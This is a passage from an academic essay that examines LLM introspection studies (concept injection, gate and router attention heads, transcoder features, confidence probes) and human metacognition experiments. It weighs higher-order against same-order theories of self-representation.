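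This result need not conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection doesn't depend on content, because whether a model notices an injection can depend on the concept even if the model can't tell which concept it was. Similarly, a smoke alarm may respond to burning toast and not to steam, even though it can't identify toast. Macar and colleagues found that the concept vectors accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation in detection rates among 500 concepts.

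The remaining disagreement is about the fourth criterion. Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads mainly affects whether the model reports a change, and another mainly affects where the model locates it. They argue from this that the model can hold information about the location without reporting it, so the report isn't a direct translation of the injection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that something in the model represents the model's states as the model's own, which higher-order and same-order theorists also need.

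The imaginary car shows how much these standards differ. Its display already meets the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality, because it correctly shows the value of h and depends on h through an internal connection. Suppose an engineer adds a circuit that uses the state of the car to decide whether the display should be on. The reading is then no longer a direct translation of h, so on Zou and colleagues' interpretation it might also meet the fourth criterion. But the engineer could add the same circuit to network B, where h represents only the obstacle.

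## Can the parts of a model that monitor be changed separately from what they monitor?

An engineer could rewire the display in the imaginary car, making it wrong about h without changing h itself. If the parts of a language model that produce self-reports are like the display, an experimenter can change them without changing what they report on, and the vehicle-target confound doesn't arise. Two studies from 2026 looked for such parts in models that can detect injected concepts.

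### One altered word in ten

Zou and colleagues used the ten-word task from the last section, in which a model has to name the word whose activations they altered or answer "none". They compared runs with an injection to "clean" runs of the same text without one, so the text could not reveal the answer.

On average, all three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) did far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, but accuracy depended heavily on the labels. Gemma was right 84 per cent of the time with digits in order, and 39 per cent with number words in shuffled order. False alarms varied even more. Llama correctly answered "none" in 97 per cent of clean runs with letters in order, but in only 13 per cent with shuffled digits. Each clean-run figure comes from just 30 prompts.

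The injected vector was three times as long as the original activation vector in Qwen, six times in Llama and five times in Gemma, but the tests with random vectors showed that size alone doesn't explain the results. Zou and colleagues also tested whether an odd word in the list would be enough to make the models pick its position. They replaced one of the ten words with the word for a concept, such as "bread", and injected nothing. The models picked that position in only 1 to 11 per cent of trials, about as often as when the replacement was a random word.

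This second control is weaker than it looks. "Bread" is an ordinary word, but adding a "bread" vector several times as long as the original activation probably results in an activation unlike any that a word produces. In Llama and Gemma, the injection came right after the first layer, before almost all of the model's processing. The model could have been treating the altered activations as a very strange word, and no replacement word would be strange in the same way.

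### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, focusing on what the heads write at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They found gate heads, which affect whether the model reports a change, and router heads, which affect which position it names.

The first step in finding the gate heads was to identify the middle layers where runs that would end in "none" began to differ from runs that would end in a position. Two searches of those layers then each selected the 32 heads whose outputs, patched together, did most to change the kind of answer. One search patched head outputs from injected runs into clean runs to make the model report a position. The other patched outputs from clean runs into injected runs to make it answer "none". The two searches agreed on about half of the heads.

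Putting clean gate outputs into injected runs raised the share of "none" answers from 38 to 82 per cent in Qwen, from 25 to 61 per cent in Llama and from 24 to 81 per cent in Gemma. The raised rates were all within eight points of the same model's rate in clean runs. Putting injected gate outputs into clean runs raised the share of position reports from 11 to 42 per cent in Qwen, from 37 to 69 per cent in Llama and from 12 to 63 per cent in Gemma. All of those reports were false, because nobody had altered any of the ten words.

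A search that optimizes for large effects can exaggerate them, as often happens with learned subspaces. But random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects, and no patch shifted the answers more than the runs that supplied the patched values did.

The router heads were easier to find. At a certain layer in each model, the activations at the last position suddenly begin to fall into ten groups, one for each injected word. Zou and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its clean value. Most replacements made no difference, and the largest drops in accuracy came from replacing one or two heads in that layer.

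The injection makes these heads attend more to the token just after the altered word, which presumably carries a trace of the change. They don't attend mainly to the altered word itself. When the researchers injected a concept at one word but forced the router heads to attend to the token after another word, Qwen named that other word in 63 per cent of trials, Llama in 70 per cent and Gemma in 36 per cent. Gemma still named the altered word in 28 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for Qwen and 4 per cent for Llama, so Gemma probably has another route for information about the injection's location.

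### Crossing the two groups

A crossed patch combines components from different runs. For example, one run might have an injection at word 2 and another at word 7. Zou and colleagues took the gate outputs from a run like the first and the router outputs from a run like the second, and put both into a clean run. If the model then names a word, it could name word 2, word 7 or another word.

The answer was usually 7. Over all pairs of different positions, Qwen named the position from the router run in 38.0 per cent of trials and the position from the gate run in 2.9 per cent. The figures were 37.8 and 3.2 per cent for Llama, and 40.1 and 4.9 per cent for Gemma. The models named the router's position more often than the gate's under all six ways of labelling the words, although the size of the effect varied. Gemma followed the router heads in 63 per cent of trials with digits in order, but in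 only 15 per cent with shuffled number words. The researchers had chosen the heads using the setting with ordered digits.

The result is also less clear in Llama than the averages suggest. Llama named each of the eight remaining positions about 4 per cent of the time, together about a third of its answers. When it named a position, it followed the router heads only about half the time, compared with about three quarters for Qwen and two thirds for Gemma.

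Another set of patches tested whether the router heads could produce a report without the gate heads. This table gives the percentage of clean runs in which the model named a position:

| Heads given outputs from an injected run | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 10.6 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
| Router heads only | 14.1 | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Gate heads only | 36.2 | 67.7 | 42.7 |
| Both groups | 50.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

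The router heads had little effect by themselves. In injected runs, too, clean gate outputs kept the share of "none" answers at 76, 54 and 74 per cent even when the router heads had outputs from an injected run. The models apparently had information about the location but didn't report it.

Zou and colleagues call this a gating mechanism. If the gate heads let the router heads' information through, the two groups together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction, calculated as for the patches to w and s earlier, is 50.3 − 36.2 − 14.1 + 10.6 = 10.6 points for Qwen, 0.5 for Llama and 21.4 for Gemma. The figures for unpatched clean runs come from only 180 prompts per model, so they could easily be off by five points. On a log-odds scale, only Gemma's interaction is clearly above zero. The evidence that the two groups have different functions is therefore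 stronger than the evidence that one gates the other, at least in Llama.

### Evidence carriers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a different two-stage mechanism in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and focused on its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. They analysed these blocks with transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a block while breaking its computation into many features.

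In the layers just after the injection, they found features they call evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction. For example, one that responds to geological terms is active when the injected concept is granite. The evidence carriers suppress gate features in later layers. These gate features are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering "No", so suppressing them leads the model to report the injection.

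Setting the top gate features to the values they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Setting them to the values they have with an injection, in runs that had none, produced false detections in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. The evidence carriers were harder to test, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. But removing all the carriers identified for the most important gate feature roughly doubled that feature's activity, as expected if they normally suppress it.

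As in the ten-word task, detecting a change was partly separate from describing it. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time. Restoring the gate features removed most of the detections but reduced this rate only to 46.2 per cent.

Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder only approximates the model, so its features may not match what the model computes. They also object to using another language model to judge free-form answers and to choosing features by a score threshold. Six months earlier, Macar and colleagues had acknowledged that the judge may introduce bias and that the role of attention is unclear. They found that no single attention head mattered much and that removing whole attention layers barely affected detection, but removing the contribution of one feed-forward block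 cut detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the ten-word study. In the ten-word task, the altered word comes earlier in the text, so only attention can carry information about it to the last position. If the vector is still present where the model answers, as in Lindsey's original experiment, a feed-forward block there can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues didn't study feed-forward blocks, and they injected at only one layer and one strength per model.

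### From separate parts to a higher-order structure

The gate patches and the crossed patches came after the altered activations at the ten words, both in the layers and in the text, so they could not have changed those activations. When Zou and colleagues put clean gate outputs into an injected run, the altered activations were still there, but the model usually answered "none". When they put injected gate outputs into a clean run, the model often reported a change that nobody had made.

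In the first mistake, an altered state occurs without a report, and in the second, a report occurs without an altered state. Kriegel treats this kind of independence as distinctive of higher-order theories. So if the gate and router heads monitor the altered activations, they do so in the way a higher-order theory describes. But the arrangement fits SOMT4, the same-order theory closest to a higher-order one, equally well.

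A same-order theorist who thinks of a conscious state as a complex could say that the patches broke up the complex but left its parts intact. That is possible, but the theorist would have to identify a connection between the altered activations and the heads beyond the ordinary flow of information through the network, and neither study looked for one.

The altered activations might also represent themselves in some way that doesn't involve the heads. The patches don't change those activations, so they provide no evidence for or against this. The experiments avoid the confound by studying something other than a self-representing state.

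In a transformer, an experimenter can easily patch any later component without changing the activations it reads, whether the component monitors them or just uses them to choose the next word. The car's display can be changed separately from h in the same way, even in network B, where it is only a gauge. So a component isn't a monitor just because it can be changed separately from what it reads. Even a real monitor might not make its target conscious. Kriegel mentions the standard example of a patient who learns in therapy that they have a repressed emotion. The patient now represents the emotion, but it can remain unconscious.

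### Representing a change or responding to it

A higher-order theory requires the monitoring part to represent its target. Singh and colleagues apply the philosopher William Ramsey's test of whether calling something a representation explains more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. For example, the metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms. Saying that the strip represents the temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature.

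Some evidence suggests that the circuits do more than pass a signal along. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, such as bread minus justice and justice minus bread. The model detected both injections for 23.3 per cent of the pairs. A mechanism that turned a single direction into "yes" could respond to at most one of the two injections. Different concepts also activate different evidence carriers but suppress many of the same gate features, roughly as we would expect if those features tracked whether something had changed, regardless of what.

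A simple rule of reporting a change whenever activations are large enough wouldn't explain the results from the gate heads in the ten-word task, either. In these heads, the concepts that models located well produced changes only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as the concepts they located badly, but the changes' alignment with what the heads respond to was 1.20 to 1.80 times as high.

Other findings suggest that the circuits merely respond. Singh and colleagues argue that a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should generalise to other abnormalities, but the models in the ten-word task didn't react to random vectors. The heads might represent something narrower, such as "somebody has added a concept here". Singh and colleagues would also want to see the model use the information for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence in its answers, but neither study tested this. Many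 of Macar and colleagues' gate features are also active in ordinary text just before or during negative answers to questions. These features may belong to a general habit of saying no, in which case they aren't about the model's own states.

We also don't know what the circuits are for. As Lindsey points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models never encountered concept injection during training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey thinks the most mundane explanation is a collection of narrow circuits, some of which may rely on mechanisms unrelated to introspection. If a state's content depends on what training shaped it to do, as teleosemantic theories hold, we can't say what the gate heads represent until we know that purpose.

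The circuits might not monitor anything when nobody is intervening. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. They could then check the reports against both the values the network computed naturally and the values they substituted. They argue that a model that is right only about substituted values is detecting anomalies rather than reading its own states. Ordinary training produced the opposite failure. The models reported natural values well, but for neurons in later layers their reports mostly didn't reflect substituted values, a sign of causal bypassing. Including substituted values in training largely fixed this.

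Even in the improved models, the attention heads that carried natural values only partly overlapped with those that carried substituted values. Many of the heads for substituted values acted like gates, attending to the relevant position only when there was an intervention. Tang and colleagues trained their models specifically for this task, and their main experiments on neurons used a model with only a billion parameters, so Zou and colleagues' gate heads may work differently. If they work the same way, they monitor injections rather than the model's ordinary states. This can't be tested with Zou and colleagues' task, because the only correct answer in a run without an injection is "none".

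## Which experiments could tell reflexive content from first-order role?

Zou and colleagues could change a model's report without changing the activations the report described, because the two were in different parts of the network. A same-order theorist needs a harder experiment that shows whether a state's content about itself has any effects that its first-order role doesn't.

Five experimental designs could help tell reflexive content from first-order role. Three are proposals, not yet published experiments: varying a state's strength independently of its own record of that strength, editing a state in ways that don't affect its first-order behaviour, and moving a state to another place in the network. Designs similar to the first and third have been published. Singh and colleagues have suggested a fourth, which separates a state's proposed content from the cue that activates it. The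 fifth, which researchers have already used in people, changes confidence while keeping performance the same.

Only the edits and the move apply to a state like h in network A, where one number is both vehicle and target. Even there, their results could count against self-representation but not establish it. The other designs need a state with parts or properties that can vary separately.

### Crossing a state's strength with its record

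Suppose the car's network decides whether there is an obstacle ahead and then bets on its decision, staking anything from 0 to 1. One activation determines how strongly the network's state represents an obstacle, and another records that strength. A bet is more useful here than a display, because the network has to use the information and not just repeat it. These are illustrative wagers under two hypotheses:

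| Actual strength | Recorded strength | Wager if the record controls it | Wager if the actual strength controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the record is always right, normal runs contain only the top and bottom rows, where the hypotheses agree, so more normal runs can't settle the question. To fill the middle rows, the experimenter has to patch in the strength from one run and the record from another, much as Zou and colleagues crossed the gate and router heads. The scene stays fixed, and both strengths have to be high enough for the network to make the same decision.

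Real results might fall in between. If the wagers were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, reading down the table, a strong record would add 0.4 whatever the actual strength, and a strong state would add 0.2 whatever the record, so the record would matter twice as much as the state. If both middle rows came out at 0.1, lower than when everything is weak, the network would probably be reacting to the mismatch. A monitor could cause this, or it could be a side effect of a combination that never normally occurs.

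The closest published experiment concerns how language models rate their confidence in their own answers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They found that the activations at the line break just after the answer held an estimate of confidence. The request for a rating comes later in the text, so the model forms this estimate before reading that it will need one.

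They then copied the activations at the line break from one question to another, leaving the second question and its answer unchanged in the prompt. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the model's confidence in high-confidence answers, and activations from high-confidence questions raised its confidence in low-confidence answers. The effect peaked at layer 26 of 62. Any foreign activations might disrupt the model, so Kumaran and colleagues also used donor questions with the same level of confidence as the recipient. These had much less effect, and swaps one token later produced no such shift.

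Other evidence suggests that the model also uses this record in normal operation. With a shorter prompt, blocking the final position's attention to the line break changed up to 21 per cent of ratings, while blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10 per cent, no more than a control did.

The experiment only partly fills the middle rows of the table, because Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's reported confidence rather than by a separate measure of how strongly it held each answer. One such measure is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Six summaries of these probabilities together explained only 10 per cent of the variation in confidence, so strongly held answers with low confidence, and weakly held answers with high confidence, are probably common in ordinary runs. An experimenter could look for the middle rows there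 without patching. But a correlation this weak might also mean that the record describes something else, and then a mismatch with these probabilities wouldn't be an error.

Kumaran and colleagues think confidence describes how well the answer fits the question. They call this a second-order account of confidence, borrowing a term from neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signals that produced the answer, while on a second-order account it comes from partly separate ones. Neither account requires confidence to represent another state, since "this answer is probably right" could be about the answer alone. The crossing can therefore show that a record has effects of its own, but a same-order theorist would still need to show that the record is about the state.

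The experiment can also fail if an edit produces abnormal activations. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this and concluded that their edits stayed within the natural range, but one edit, which added a direction for high or low confidence at the line break, went slightly outside it. At the stronger of its two main settings, the cosine similarity between the edited and original activations was 0.992 to 0.994, while activations from different questions normally have a similarity of at least 0.998. However, the same edit one token later disturbed the activations about as much and had no effect on confidence, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect at the line break.

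The crossing suits SOMT4, where one part of a state represents another. It also works on SOMT2, where the record is part of what it describes, but changing the record also changes the total, so the experimenter has to measure the actual strength after the patch. The middle rows don't exist for network A.

### Edits that first-order behaviour ignores

An experimenter can still edit a state that has no separate record, and look for changes that its first-order outputs ignore. Grant and colleagues provide a way to define these. If ψ is everything the network computes from a state onwards, and X is a set of states, the behavioural null-space contains every change v that makes no difference to the result:

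N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Null-spaces have been used to say when an abnormal state is harmless, and they could also help to separate reflexive content from first-order role. Let ψ₁ map the internal state to first-order outputs, such as braking and steering, and let ψ₂ map it to self-directed ones, such as displays and wagers. The experimenter finds changes to the state that lie in the null-space of ψ₁, and so leave the first-order outputs the same, and tests whether they affect the self-directed outputs.

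For example, suppose a state has three activations, a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5. The brake pressure equals a, the display shows a + b, and nothing uses c. Raising b to 0.6 changes the display from 1.1 to 1.4 but doesn't change the brake pressure. Raising c to 0.9 changes neither.

On SOMT1 the whole state represents itself, so raising c changes its reflexive content just as raising b does. If reflexive content drives the display, the display should respond to both. It responds only to b, so either the state doesn't represent c or that part of its content has no effect on the display. A gauge wired to a + b would produce the same results without any self-representation.

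If the display had responded to all three activations, a gauge wired to all three would have explained that too. So a positive result can't favour SOMT1 over a gauge, but a negative result can raise a problem for SOMT1. For example, a real state might have 1,000 activations, while its self-reports respond to changes along only ten directions. The theorist would then have to explain why the state's content about the other 990 dimensions has no effect on the self-reports, or adopt a weaker version on which the state represents only some of its properties.

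An experiment can easily miss an edit's effect on the first-order role. If it records only whether the brake is on or off, it will miss a change in brake pressure. The set X may also be too small. For example, if X includes only daytime driving, the experiment won't detect a change in braking at night.

Even with a complete X and a precise measurement, unchanged behaviour doesn't guarantee an unchanged role. Grant and colleagues point out that a change can leave the final result the same and still alter what some layer does along the way. For example, an edit might make the network overestimate both the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, so that the errors cancel and the car brakes at the right moment. If the display then changed, it might be responding to the new estimates and not to anything the state represents about itself. The experimenter should therefore check the intermediate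 layers as well as the brake.

### Moving the state

Suppose the top drawer has a note on it that reads "This drawer sticks." If somebody moves the note to another drawer, it is now about that one. A note that reads "The top drawer sticks" is about the top drawer wherever the note is. People will treat the two notes the same way as long as both stay on the top drawer, but moving them shows the difference.

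We can do the same with a state. Suppose the car has two cameras, and the network keeps their readings in a left slot and a right slot. Each slot can also hold a mark that makes the car ignore a reading as unreliable. The car brakes if the average of the readings it doesn't ignore is above 0.5. The left slot now holds 0.8 and a mark, and the right slot holds 0.4, so the car uses the 0.4 and doesn't brake.

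The mark might mean that the reading in this slot, the reading in the left slot, or the reading of 0.8 is unreliable. Two edits distinguish these possibilities. One swaps the entire contents of the slots, so that the 0.8 and its mark are on the right. The other moves only the mark.

| What the mark is about | Whole contents swapped | Only the mark moved |
|---|---|---|
| The slot it is in | Ignores 0.8, doesn't brake | Ignores 0.4, brakes |
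| The left slot | Ignores 0.4, brakes | Ignores 0.8, doesn't brake |
| The reading of 0.8 | Ignores 0.8, doesn't brake | Ignores 0.8, doesn't brake |

Each hypothesis predicts a different pair of results, but one pair could also occur if the car can't read marks in the right slot. Moving the mark there would then have the same effect as deleting it, and the car would average 0.8 and 0.4, get 0.6 and brake. The car would also brake if the mark were about its own slot, but it would then ignore the 0.4 and brake as if for 0.8. Measuring the brake pressure would help distinguish these cases.

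A transformer suits this experiment because it uses the same weights at every position in the text, so a state copied from the third word to the seventh goes through the same circuitry. But the copied state may also carry information about its original position, which could make content about "this state" look like content about the third word.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three mechanisms that language models use to look things up in a text. Suppose a model is given "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie." and is asked what Ann loves. A positional mechanism stores the fact that the answer is in the second pair, a lexical one searches for the pair that contains Ann, and a reflexive one uses a pointer that comes from the word "pie" and points back to it. An experimenter can tell the positional and reflexive mechanisms apart by patching the stored value into a run on "Sam loves pie. Bea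 loves figs." The positional mechanism then gives "figs" and the reflexive one gives "pie". If the new text doesn't contain "pie", the reflexive mechanism fails.

The paper calls this pointer self-referential because of where it comes from. But after the patch, it still picks out "pie", wherever "pie" now is, rather than whatever is in the pointer's new surroundings. A representation can therefore originate in the thing it represents without having content of the form "this state".

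Under Kidd's rule, part of a conscious state represents whatever accompanies that part. An experimenter can also test this rule by moving the part into a slot with a different reading. If the effects still depend on the old slot, the part's content was not about "this state."

The same applies to a strictly self-representing state like h. If h were moved to another slot and the network still treated it as a report on the old slot, that would count against the claim that h is only about itself. But if the effects moved with h, a gauge in the new slot would also explain them. Likewise, a car in which each slot's mark switches off the reading next to it would produce the top row of the table, whether or not the mark represents anything.

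### Separating the content from its cue

A monitor has to detect its target through some cue, and Singh and colleagues worry that it may track only the cue. Their example is a rule that reports an alteration whenever the activation vector exceeds a certain length. They propose testing such a feature on long, unaltered vectors and on altered vectors of ordinary length.

Suppose the feature responds to any vector with a length above 15. Changing a normal state from (6, 8) to (8, 6) is an intervention, but the length stays at 10, so the feature would not respond. An unusual input might produce (12, 16) without any intervention, and the feature would respond because the length is 20. A real monitor of interventions would do the opposite in both cases. Most injection experiments leave out both cases and compare normal states with states that are altered and long. Zou and colleagues partly addressed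 this by injecting random vectors as long as the concept vectors, which the models mostly failed to detect. But these injections were interventions too, so they did not test a long, unaltered state.

Passing this test would rule out only one cue. The feature might still respond to an unusual direction, or to a state that doesn't fit the surrounding text. The experimenter can't remove every cue, because any mechanism that detects interventions relies on some trace of them. If a patch replaced all of a layer's activations with those from another ordinary run, the later layers couldn't detect the change. The experimenter can therefore show at most that the mechanism doesn't rely on one particular trace.

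Plunkett and colleagues, whose experiment Singh and colleagues describe, removed a different kind of cue. They trained GPT-4o to choose flats, fridges, holidays and the like for 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five features. The model saw only examples of the choices, never the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, it gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights driving its choices. Common sense about what people like couldn't explain this, because the weights were random and a model without the training gave guesses almost unrelated to them. But as Plunkett and colleagues note, the training may have given the model a stored description of its preferences along with the preferences themselves. The model would then be reporting that description instead of monitoring its decisions, which is another case of causal bypassing.

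This is partly why Singh and colleagues also want to see how the rest of the network uses the feature. They compare it to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that represented its own processing as abnormal might hedge or recheck its answer in a conversation where nobody had mentioned injections.

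The model may also hedge because the injection makes it worse at the task and therefore less sure of itself. To test this, an experimenter could restore the normal outputs of the gate heads while leaving the injection in place, which would stop most of the reports. If the hedging also stopped, it probably depended on the same detection as the reports and not directly on the damage. If the hedging continued, there would be less reason to think that the model uses the detection as information.

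Singh and colleagues call all of this evidence defeasible, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also treat a monitor's being separable from what it monitors as a sign of introspection, not part of its definition, since some theories allow the two to be inseparable. They are inseparable in network A, where the cue for h's value and the content about h's value are the same number. A state that represented itself as abnormal would be easier to test, because abnormality and length are different properties even in the same state.

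### Changing confidence but not performance

When people see something clearly, they are usually both more accurate and more confident, so a brain signal that correlates with one will tend to correlate with the other. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) tried to change confidence directly without changing accuracy.

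Seventeen people in a scanner judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers kept the task hard enough that people were right about 75 per cent of the time. They then trained a classifier to tell high from low confidence using patterns of activity in frontal and parietal brain regions.

Ten of the participants came back for four days of neurofeedback. On each trial they tried to make a disc on the screen as large as possible by changing their brain activity, and a larger disc earned them more money. The disc's size depended on how well their activity matched their own pattern for high confidence on two of the days and for low confidence on the other two. The two pairs of days were at least a week apart. Nobody told the participants what determined the disc's size. When later asked to guess which kind of training had come first,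 five were right and four were wrong.

If confidence depends only on the strength of the perceptual signal, it should change only when the signal does, and accuracy should then change too. If confidence comes from a later and partly separate process, it can change without accuracy changing. In tests before and after the training, confidence moved in the expected direction in 16 of 20 cases, nine out of ten for high confidence and seven out of ten for low. If either direction were equally likely, 16 or more matches would happen about 0.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not detectably change.

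The effects were uneven. In a model fitted to the results, a first week of high-confidence training raised confidence by 0.37 points, while low-confidence training lowered it by about a third as much. The coin-flip calculation also treats each person's two results as independent, although the first week's training partly carried over into the second. Ten people are too few to rule out a small change in accuracy. However, the scans from before the training support the same conclusion. The strength of the left-or-right signal in people's brain activity predicted whether they were correct, but did not reliably predict how confident they were.

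The training may have changed only how people used the rating scale. Cortese and colleagues tested this with meta-d′, a measure of how well someone's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Being more willing to say "4" shouldn't affect meta-d′. It fell after high-confidence training, which suggests more than a change in how people used the scale. But it didn't change after low-confidence training, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

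They concede that the objection is hard to settle, because a critic can always say that an experiment changed only the report, not the confidence itself. They suggest looking at how people combine evidence. Someone who can use both the dots and a second cue should rely more on whichever seems more reliable, so a real change in confidence about the dots should change how much weight that person gives them. This would be evidence that the confidence is used, which is the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues ask for in language models.

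These results are awkward for the view that a perceptual state strictly represents its own strength and that confidence expresses this content. Such a state couldn't change what it represents without changing its strength. A defender could reply that the strength did change, but not enough to affect accuracy, or that confidence is a separate judgment and not the state's reflexive content. The second reply makes the theory harder to test, because confidence was its most measurable output.

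### A model that can decline to answer

A similar experiment on a language model shows how hard it is to keep performance fixed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and an option to decline. They added a direction for high or low confidence to the model's activations just before it answered. The model declined 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

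As the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5 to 93 per cent, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. The extra questions were presumably harder for it, so the drop doesn't show whether the model became worse at answering. A cleaner experiment would remove the option to decline, make the model answer every question under both pushes, and check whether it chose the same answers.

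It is also unclear whether the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions where that preference was slight. Adding the direction might therefore make declining less likely without changing how the model rates its answers. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift in probability from declining to answering. But the model declines whenever declining is the most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same as the effect it is supposed to explain.

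They also asked models to state their confidence in a separate run. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for the probabilities it gave to the answers. Stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result suggests that whatever produces the self-report also plays some part in the decision to decline, unlike a gauge that only feeds a display. But this is a correlation, so the self-report and the decision might still have a common cause.

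### Seeing equally well with different awareness

An experimenter can look for conditions in which people perform equally well but report different amounts of awareness, instead of training them. *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (Lau and Passingham, 2006) did this with metacontrast masking, in which a second shape appears around a briefly shown one and makes it harder to see. With the right timing, people could identify the first shape equally well in two conditions but said they had seen it more often in one. Brain scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex in that condition. FORRT's atlas of replications has an entry of the same title, which lists one successful replication, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016.

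The argument depends entirely on the match. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the experiment and found that the difference in awareness disappeared when they measured performance with a task that response bias can't affect. Equal scores can hide unequal perception. Suppose people have to say whether a shape was present, and it is present half the time. In one condition they say yes on 75 per cent of the trials with a shape and 25 per cent of those without. In the other, where they are readier to say yes, the figures are 95 and 45 per cent. They are right 75 per cent of the time in both. The standard measure of sensitivity is

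d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It comes to 1.35 in the first condition and 1.77 in the second. People who reported more awareness in the second condition might simply be seeing better, so the experimenter wouldn't have held the first-order role fixed.

Patients with blindsight seem to show a larger gap between performance and awareness. *A little history goes a long way* describes imaging studies of a patient who has blindsight in only part of the visual field. The patient's prefrontal cortex was more active during conscious perception than during blindsight. This comparison is attractive because both conditions occur in the same brain.

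In blindsight too, the gap between performance and reported awareness depends on how the experimenter asks. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* discusses a patient known as G.Y., who was reluctant to say that a stimulus was there until he was told to guess if unsure. Some researchers attribute his original reluctance to impaired metacognition, which would make it part of the condition rather than a measurement error. In *Seeing without Seeing*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in another patient, GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR had very poor conscious vision rather than unconscious vision. Patients who can answer only "seen" or "not seen" may report faint awareness as none. In the stroke patients of *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, visual performance and awareness were closely correlated,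 so the classic description of blindsight may not fit most of them.

Even a perfect match would hold constant only what people can do with what they see. Two perceptual states might support equally good guesses and still represent the shape differently, just as two different distance estimates can make the car brake at the same moment. The prefrontal difference is also compatible with both theories. A higher-order theorist can interpret it as the separate state that represents the perception, while Kriegel expects prefrontal activity as part of the process that joins a perception to the awareness of it.
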